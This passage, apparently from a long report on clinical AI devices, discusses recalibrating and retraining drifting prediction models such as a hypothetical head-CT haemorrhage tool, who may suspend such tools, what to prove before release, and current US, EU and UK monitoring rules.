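| Low | 3,829 | 0.28% | 0.0028 | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 2 |

The old risks would have predicted 276 haemorrhages a year, while the new ones predict the 100 that occur. A hospital that doesn't know the cause of the error can still look for the multiplier that makes the predicted total match the actual one.

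Statisticians call this intercept recalibration, because multiplying the odds by 0.184 is the same as adding a constant, −1.69, to their logarithm. Logistic recalibration also estimates a slope, *b*, which corrects risks that are too extreme or too cautious:

ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(old odds)

Recalibration with a positive slope keeps the scans in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot improve the area under the curve or help a tool that has become worse at telling haemorrhages from healthy scans.

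The correction can still change who gets a flag. If the hospital flags every scan with a risk above 10%, the tool will stop flagging scans whose old risk was between 10% and 38%, including some from patients with haemorrhages. The correction can also be wrong for a subgroup. If the milder patients all came through one new clinic, applying the clinic's multiplier to emergency scans would turn a true risk of 67% into a reported 27%.

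### Recalibrating or refitting

Refitting re-estimates all of a model's coefficients from recent data. It can correct more kinds of error than recalibration but needs more data. Several studies suggest that hospitals should try recalibration first.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested both on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model on 2,853 patients from 2007–2009 and followed it through 10,948 later transplants, with about 456 patients and 60 deaths each quarter.

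| Strategy, repeated every quarter | Area under the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the intercept | 0.605 | 0.113 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 0.601 | 0.113 |
| Refit the whole model | 0.570 | 0.118 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. Refitting estimated 15 numbers from 60 deaths and made the ranking worse. When each update used two years of data, refitting did as well as recalibration but no better. The study updated the model with each quarter's patients before moving to the next quarter, although their one-year outcomes would not yet have been known. It is therefore better evidence of how much data each method needs than of how quickly a hospital could act.

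Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in the student surveys. Refitting on 250 newly labelled students, only 19 to 27 of whom had attempted suicide, lowered the area under the curve by about 0.04, and intercept recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 2,000 students and roughly 160 to 225 attempts, intercept recalibration met the researchers' standard for close calibration in at least 92% of repetitions. These numbers are a rough guide for other tools because they come from a survey score with 14 simple inputs.

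A small refit can also produce strange results. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated, for Chinese patients, a model that predicts complications after lung surgery. Recalibrating the intercept roughly halved every patient's predicted odds of complications. In the fully revised version, open-chest surgery lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The area under the curve rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, well within the margin of error.

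Some evidence supports refitting a model rather than recalibrating it. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* reports that a formal test selected refitting in both datasets. But the Brier score after refitting was only 0.001 better than after logistic recalibration (0.157 versus 0.158 in one dataset, and 0.266 versus 0.267 in the other).

Sometimes the best response is to leave the model alone. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a period with no drift, and every updating method led to worse calibration than leaving the model unchanged.

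Model updates that help patients on average may not help every subgroup. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery across 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They recalibrated the models whenever overall calibration slipped. This narrowed some performance gaps between Black and White patients or between men and women, but widened others. A hospital should therefore repeat its subgroup comparison after every update, even a simple recalibration.

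### Retraining after an alarm

The Toronto study by Subasri and colleagues tested retraining that starts when a shift alarm sounds. They trained a model to predict death in hospital on records from 2010 to 2018, then simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020 with a daily check for shift. After an alarm, they retrained the model on data from recent patients. The best settings used the previous 60 days of data, which allowed for delays in recording outcomes, and a stricter alarm limit of 1% instead of 5%.

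Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. During the pandemic it also worked better than leaving the model unchanged, with a reported gain of 0.44 in the area under the curve. That figure is hard to believe. Even if the updated model had been perfect, the unchanged one would have scored at most 0.56, little better than chance, while the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the disease groups the paper describes. In the same study, training across hospitals gained 0.04 to 0.05. The researchers also chose the best settings from many, apparently using the same 18 months, which tends to inflate the result. Retraining after an alarm plausibly helps, but a hospital should not plan on a gain of that size.

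The study also found risks in retraining. Using data from longer periods led to overfitting and made the model lose what it had learned earlier. Adding more data from community hospitals steadily worsened its performance at academic hospitals.

Subasri and colleagues also warn of feedback loops. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment cut the share of flagged patients who went into shock from 60% to 36%. A model retrained on these records would learn the lower figure as the risk for such patients. If it then stopped flagging them, clinicians would treat fewer of them early and more would go into shock. To prevent this, the retraining data need to record who received treatment or include outcomes from a silent trial.

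A retrained model can also fail its tests while the old one is performing poorly on the ward. In AEGIS, Afdideh and colleagues therefore decide separately whether the new model is fit for release and whether the current model is at risk. In their sepsis demonstration, badly corrupted data reduced the new model's sensitivity to 43%, and the system rejected it while raising an alarm about the model in use. A hospital in this position would have no safe version to install and would have to restrict or suspend the tool. The thresholds were illustrative, and the drift score measures only changes in the inputs.

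### What a manufacturer may change

A hospital can repair its own data feed, and some products let it adjust the threshold. The manufacturer is normally responsible for retraining an AI-enabled device, and it needs a new FDA submission for a significant change unless an authorised change control plan covers it. A 2022 law gave the FDA power to authorise these plans.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The FDA's December 2024 guidance of the same title explains these three parts in more detail. The changes should be few and specific, and the manufacturer should decide in advance what test each one must pass. The plan should also state whether updates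 will be automatic and whether they will be the same at every hospital. The manufacturer should tell users on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance.

Under that text, the maker of the haemorrhage tool could plan to retrain it on new scans of the same type, extend it to another make of scanner, or improve it for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use, so the plan could not cover changing it from a triage tool into one that rules out haemorrhage without a radiologist.

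If a retrained model fails its planned test, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and so illegal to sell. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. A plan is therefore most useful for problems the manufacturer foresaw, and may not cover an unexpected failure in one subgroup.

A correction counts as a recall when the product breaks the law the FDA enforces. If the haemorrhage tool performs as authorised and an update raises its sensitivity from 90% to 92%, the update is an improvement rather than a recall. If the tool sometimes attaches a result to the wrong patient, the fix is probably a recall, even if the manufacturer delivers it over the internet in an hour. Correcting an update that the manufacturer released in breach of its plan would probably be a recall too. A hospital that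 changes its own threshold is not carrying out a recall, because a recall is an action by the firm.

### Who can switch the tool off

Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should answer "Who has the authority?" before introducing a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into three decisions: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. The article suggests testing the arrangements with drills and incident reviews.

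At the hypothetical hospital, any radiologist could disregard a flag, and the radiologist in charge of the shift could suspend the tool at any hour without waiting for a committee. Restarting it should require two people, one responsible for patient care and one for the monitoring data, because restarting is less urgent than suspending and staff face more pressure to declare the problem solved.

Leaving the tool on is sometimes safer than suspending it. If sensitivity falls to 80% in all patients, the tool still flags about 33 haemorrhages a month and misses about four more than before. Switching it off for a month would send all 33 back to the ordinary queue. Keeping it on is reasonable if staff know about the decline and never treat an unflagged scan as clear. Restricting its use has a similar drawback. Excluding patients over 85, for example, would lose the benefit of moving 48 of their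 60 haemorrhages a year up the queue, even at 80% sensitivity. The case for suspending the tool is stronger if it swamps radiologists with false flags or gives results for the wrong patient.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a nominal human check provides. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each image without knowing how often clinicians catch the tool's errors. If it keeps using a tool whose performance has dropped, it should therefore audit those checks.

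While the tool is off, clinicians need a substitute they already know how to use. For head CT, this could be the old queue, with a rule that the technician phones a radiologist about any patient with a serious head injury or sudden confusion. For sepsis, nurses could return to a paper checklist. The screen should say that the tool is unavailable, because staff could mistake a blank space for a negative result. The hospital should also review patients the tool assessed while it was faulty, starting with any whose care depended on its output.

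The tool can keep running silently during the suspension to give the hospital evidence for the restart. After a repair to the data feed, a few normal days and matching scores on the fixed test scans may be enough. A retrained model needs more evidence. Showing that its sensitivity is above 80% would require about 108 haemorrhages, which would take the hospital 11 weeks to collect.

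## Deciding what to prove before release and who monitors afterwards

A developer can often look for a fault in a premarket test or leave it for monitoring to find. A premarket test may delay the tool for every patient, while monitoring finds the fault only after some patients have been exposed to it. A question belongs before release if it meets three conditions:

- The fault could cause severe harm.
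- The developer can name the patients affected and recruit enough of them.
- Monitoring would take a long time to reveal the fault.

A question can wait if its cause lies in local or future conditions and monitoring would catch the fault before it did much damage.

If the haemorrhage tool had a ten-point gap in patients over 85, one hospital's chart would take about 14 months to reveal it, and the tool would miss about seven extra haemorrhages in that time. A gap built into the model affects every hospital from the first day, so if 100 hospitals each watched only their own results, the tool would miss about 700 extra haemorrhages before the typical alarm. A developer could find the same gap with 199 archived haemorrhages from each age group, without exposing any patient to the tool's errors.

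| Question about the haemorrhage tool | Severe harm? | Can the developer test it? | How soon would monitoring reveal it? | When to answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it miss more bleeds in patients over 85? | Yes | Yes, from archives | About 14 months at one hospital | Before release |
| Does it do worse on small bleeds or after brain surgery? | Yes | Yes, from archives | Months to years, if staff record these traits | Before release |
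| Does the threshold suit this hospital? | Possibly | No, it depends on local patients and scanners | Weeks, in a silent trial | At each hospital, before launch |
| Will a scanner upgrade change its scores? | Possibly | No, the upgrade does not exist yet | Days to weeks, if the flag rate jumps | After release |
| Will radiologists start to treat unflagged scans as clear? | Yes | Only partly | Weeks, from reading times | Both |
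| Is it worse for women over 85 on one particular scanner? | Yes | Barely, since it could take 133,000 consecutive scans | Many years at one hospital | After release, with pooled data |

The rule leads to different decisions for a low-risk tool. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's example of low-risk advice is to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy. Suppose an app gives this advice after a user describes a rash. It may be wrong more often for people with darker skin, on whom redness is harder to see, but an error usually means a few more days of itching. The developer could detect that gap after release by messaging users a week after they get the advice, so it doesn't have to be tested beforehand. But the developer should check before release that the app sends a user with a swollen face and trouble breathing to emergency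 care. Written test cases are enough for a first check.

Some questions fall between the two categories. One example is how accurate DermaSensor is on darker skin, which meets the first and third conditions but not the second, because skin cancer is so rare in patients with darker skin. In such cases, a regulator can keep the device off the market, restrict it to patients like those in the trial, or allow its release with a deadline for the missing evidence.

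### Human studies and clearances that expire

Lee, Joseph Ross, Joshua Sharfstein, Tinglong Dai and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective evaluation or issue time-limited clearances that lapse without confirmatory data. In Optometry Times' *Study suggests association between publicly traded companies selling AI-enabled medical devices* (2025), Dai describes the choice as requiring human studies first or giving "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work".

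Archived scans can show whether a tool finds a haemorrhage, but not whether patients recover better as a result. This is the best argument for human studies, stronger than the recall figures. Few manufacturers have studied whether their tools improve recovery. A 2026 article gives the count in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Without such studies, hospitals may spend money and attention on accurate tools that don't help anyone.

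The delay depends on what the study has to prove. Ten hospitals like the hypothetical one would take about two months to collect the 8,500 consecutive scans needed to detect a ten-point gap in patients over 85. Proving a benefit to patients takes much longer. Suppose 20% of patients with a haemorrhage die within a month, and the tool would cut that to 18%. A trial would need about 6,000 patients with haemorrhages in each group, and ten hospitals would take almost two and a half years to recruit both groups. Meanwhile, for every 100 hospitals without the tool, about 3,750 haemorrhages a month that it would have flagged would stay in the ordinary queue.

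An expiring clearance avoids most of this delay. One hundred hospitals, perhaps introducing the tool in random order, could supply the same 12,000 patients in three months. The manufacturer would also have a strong reason to finish the study, because its right to sell the product would depend on it. Patients would still bear the risk until the results arrived, so an expiring clearance is a poor substitute for a subgroup test that the developer could run on archived scans.

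Expiry would also create work for the FDA. If the roughly 1,195 distinct devices on its list all had three-year clearances, it would have about 400 renewals a year to review. Hospitals that had reorganised their work around a tool could lose it at short notice, which would put pressure on the FDA to extend the deadline. Limiting expiry to devices with a serious unanswered question would reduce both problems. The FDA could also let only the untested claim lapse. For example, a skin cancer device without evidence on darker skin could remain on sale for the patients in whom its maker had shown it to be accurate.

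### Earlier release with firm monitoring

The FDA is considering the opposite trade for devices that use generative AI, in which it would "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in return for more monitoring after release (Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026).

A conventional test covers a representative sample of inputs, but people can ask a generative tool almost anything. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA's view that the range of inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing to be practical.

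Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, adds an economic argument. A premarket study tests one version of a model on one set of patients, months before launch. The company has to pay for the study before it earns any revenue, which can bankrupt a small developer. It can pay for monitoring from sales, and monitoring can detect failures that no premarket study could have predicted.

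The argument for leaving some testing until after release is convincing for scanner upgrades and new diseases. It is much less convincing for a subgroup that the developer could have identified beforehand, because a single test before launch can find a gap that already exists. Waiting also shifts some of the risk from investors to the first patients, who may not know that evidence about the tool is still being gathered.

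Monitoring also has to be enforceable, because a manufacturer has less reason to look for problems once its product is selling. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that FDA guidance already allows postmarket data to settle some questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to allow this in practice. Lenz also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

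A staged release would limit the number of patients at risk. Ren and colleagues mention controlled market introduction with enhanced monitoring as an alternative to immediate wide adoption, if further evidence confirms that less rigorous routes to market lead to more problems. Suppose the haemorrhage tool starts at ten hospitals that share their results. In two months, they would together see about 100 haemorrhages in patients over 85. With a ten-point gap in sensitivity, the tool would miss about ten extra haemorrhages, compared with about 100 if 100 hospitals had started together.

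### Repeated validation at each hospital

In a 2023 commentary, Youssef and colleagues argued that recurring local validation should replace external validation, the usual test of a model at a hospital that did not help build it. Each hospital would test the model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. A good result at one outside hospital gives limited assurance about the next, as four health systems found when they tested Epic's second sepsis model, and the result also goes out of date. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* similarly describes recurrent local monitoring as a central part of managing AI over its life.

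Local validation causes little delay at a large hospital and tests whether a tool works for that hospital's own patients, but the hospital has to do the work. If a specialist takes five minutes to reread each scan, the yearly audit of 400 unflagged scans takes about 33 hours for one tool. Many hospitals don't do this work yet, and some of the 58% that reported monitoring their models in 2024 may have checked too few patients to learn anything about a subgroup.

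Small hospitals see too few cases for some tests, whatever their budget. A hospital that does 500 head CT scans a year would see about 50 haemorrhages, only six of them in patients over 85. It would take almost three years to collect the 139 haemorrhages that a silent trial needs to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points. Almost any hospital can therefore use local validation to check the data feed and the threshold, but local validation can't replace large outside tests of subgroups.

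### The case against heavier requirements

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. If a small change in how a firm describes a product triggers much stricter requirements, firms will design around them instead of making the products safer. The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm from too much caution as well as too little, such as when an app sends too many people to hospital.

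These are good arguments for the sorting rule, because a developer who must answer every question before release will spend money on questions that matter little. But they don't justify skipping a question about a severe harm that can be tested before release. The Chamber accepts that validation and postmarket controls should match the risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which controls each level of risk requires.

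Hospitals worry more about who will do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other organisations, argued in a letter to the FDA (AHA, 2025) that vendors must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell, partly because hospitals often cannot see how a model works. Some rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor AI, and the association says many of them have not adopted it for this reason. Requiring every hospital to run its own monitoring programme could widen the gap in adoption and deny the tools to patients who already have less access to specialists.

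The association suggests giving manufacturers a simpler 510(k) process, with fewer separate applications for new uses of the same product, in exchange for detailed monitoring plans. It also asks federal agencies to consider grants, training and technical help for hospitals.

The AHA is less persuasive when it asks for monitoring standards to exclude decision-support software that is not legally a device. It says the extra work could delay tools that hospitals need for only a few months, but the legal definition is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong score can do. A hospital should classify an exempt risk score using the same questions it uses for a device, even if the FDA has no role in it.

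Vendors can't do all the monitoring either. They usually don't know which patients turned out to have the condition, and they have a commercial interest in the results.

### United States: few duties to measure performance

The binding duties in the United States are mostly to report harm and check design changes. Lenz notes that under the FDA's quality rules, a released product must be verified again if its design changes. But a tool can get worse without a design change.

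The FDA has asked for advice on this problem but has not yet set requirements. In September 2025 it published a request for comment, *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. The agency acknowledged that manufacturers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how organisations respond when performance declines, and what barriers and incentives they have encountered.

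The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes into more detail but creates no duties either. The FDA suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Developers would test the finished product on benchmarks, including by subgroup, and then confirm the results in more realistic clinical settings. After release, they might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for drift. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority for all of this.

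According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper drew more than 500 comments offering widely varying advice. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) acknowledges that few established protocols exist for who should monitor generative tools and how. It asks the FDA to avoid burdensome mandates and work through public-private partnerships.

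The FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include finalising its January 2025 draft and drafting guidance on generative AI, Taylor reports. The agency took comments on its list of priorities until 30 November 2026. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later. Formal policy on generative AI could likewise take months or years.

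In November 2026 Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI-enabled devices in clinical use. Health Data Management reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework, which should measure performance over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The project could supply the shared measurements that individual hospitals lack, but it will probably start with volunteers, which may be better at monitoring than most hospitals.

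### Europe: firmer duties with few technical details

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to monitor every device they sell rather than wait for complaints. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025), in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, explain that a manufacturer must actively and systematically collect data on quality, performance and safety, in proportion to the device's risk. It must also report serious incidents and look for trends in minor ones.

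The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled devices that need a third-party assessment. Manufacturers will have to monitor whether the AI still meets the Act's requirements. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, check the quality of input data under their control, watch for unexpected outputs and report incidents. They will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That is short for subgroup monitoring, since the hypothetical hospital would see only about 30 haemorrhages in patients over 85 in that time.

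The Act entered into force in August 2024, but as originally passed it would apply these duties to medical devices only from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. Hospitals have time to prepare with or without the delay.

The duties are binding but leave the technical choices open. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the EU rules nor the FDA's guidance specifies which measurements should trigger an update, what decline is unacceptable or how to test for drift. Two manufacturers could both comply while one tracks each age group separately and the other tracks only an overall figure.

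The European Society of Radiology has tried to fill in some of the detail. Fourteen experts voted on draft recommendations in two rounds, and 12 statements reached the required 75% agreement. They ask manufacturers to:

- provide a monitoring platform when the tool goes live
- show baseline accuracy there, with its uncertainty
- review the results with hospitals periodically, for example every six to 12 months
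- let every hospital that uses the tool request combined results.

The society also wants hospitals to collect data systematically instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer it. It supports common technical standards, so that a hospital with 20 AI tools doesn't need 20 monitoring systems. These recommendations are useful, but catching a fault like the one after the Scottish scanner upgrade requires an automatic alarm, because a review every six months would be far too slow.

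Lack of awareness is another obstacle. In a survey by the society, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and postmarket surveillance.

In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to run a postmarket surveillance system and report serious incidents. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, has also set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission collected evidence until February 2026. Its advice will not bind manufacturers or hospitals unless the government or the regulator acts on it.

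| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse event reporting | Binding | Manufacturers, importers and, for some events, hospitals |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Proposed, and nonbinding even when final | Nobody yet |
| FDA request for comment and discussion paper | Consultations | Nobody |
| ECRI's evaluation framework | In development, seeking hospitals | Hospitals that choose to join |
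| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Manufacturers |
| EU AI Act duties for AI-enabled devices | Law, but not yet applicable | Manufacturers and hospitals, from 2027 or later |
| European Society of Radiology recommendations | Voluntary | Nobody |
| Great Britain's surveillance regulations | Binding | Manufacturers |
| Advice of the UK's national commission | Advisory | Nobody |

### A workable division of the work

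No single organisation has all the patients, outcome data, technical knowledge and legal power that monitoring needs. A sensible division of the work gives each task to the organisation that can do it most cheaply, with some protection against conflicts of interest.

| | Before release or launch | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Test the named subgroups and publish the results with confidence intervals | Announce updates, supply scores and version numbers, and fix faults in the model |
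| Hospital | Run a silent trial and set the local threshold | Record equipment changes, share results, and suspend a faulty tool |
| Shared registry | Keep test scans that developers can't see | Combine results, audit a random sample and chart subgroups |
| Regulator | Decide which questions need answers before release | Set and enforce deadlines for the rest |

The registry is the most important thing missing, and a calculation shows strong grounds for creating it. Suppose 100 hospitals each send it 40 scans a year that the tool did not flag, half of them from patients over 85. The 2,000 scans from these patients would include about 23 missed haemorrhages if the tool's sensitivity is 90% and about 46 if it is 80%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Reviewing each hospital's 40 scans would take a specialist a little over three hours, a tenth of the time for a 400-scan audit that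 could not reliably distinguish the two sensitivities on its own.

Rereading all 4,000 scans at an assumed $300 an hour would cost $100,000, or 20 cents for each of the 500,000 scans the hospitals take in a year. Software, legal agreements and staff would cost extra, probably more than the rereading. Hospitals would still need their own charts to catch local faults.

Small hospitals benefit most from this arrangement. A rural hospital without a statistician could send a few scans, receive the national results for its model of scanner, and focus its own work on the data feed and the flag rate.

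Hospitals hold the data on patients' outcomes, while manufacturers hold the model's scores and know when it changed, and each may be reluctant to share. A hospital can get access most easily before it signs the contract, which should entitle it to export every score, receive notice of updates and publish its results. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used to develop and test a device, in something like a nutrition label. The registry can collect summary counts instead of most images, but it needs the audited scans themselves, with patients' names removed. It should also let manufacturers see the results for their own products, since they have to fix any faults.

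Checking a clinical AI tool brings in no revenue, and a hospital that isn't paid for using the tool has little money to check it. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, complains that payment for AI-enabled devices is often unclear or unavailable, especially from Medicare, according to 24x7's *AdvaMed unveils AI policy roadmap to guide medtech regulation and innovation*.

Charging manufacturers a registry fee for each scan would be fairer to small hospitals than a fixed subscription, though manufacturers would pass some of the fee on to them through higher prices, as the AHA says already happens with FDA application fees. Medicare could also pay for a high-risk tool only if the hospital takes part in the registry. It set a similar condition in 2012, when it agreed to cover heart valves implanted through a catheter if hospitals entered the patients in a national registry. For AI, hospitals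 that can't export the data should get an exemption or direct help. Otherwise, the rule would deny payment to the hospitals that most need the support.
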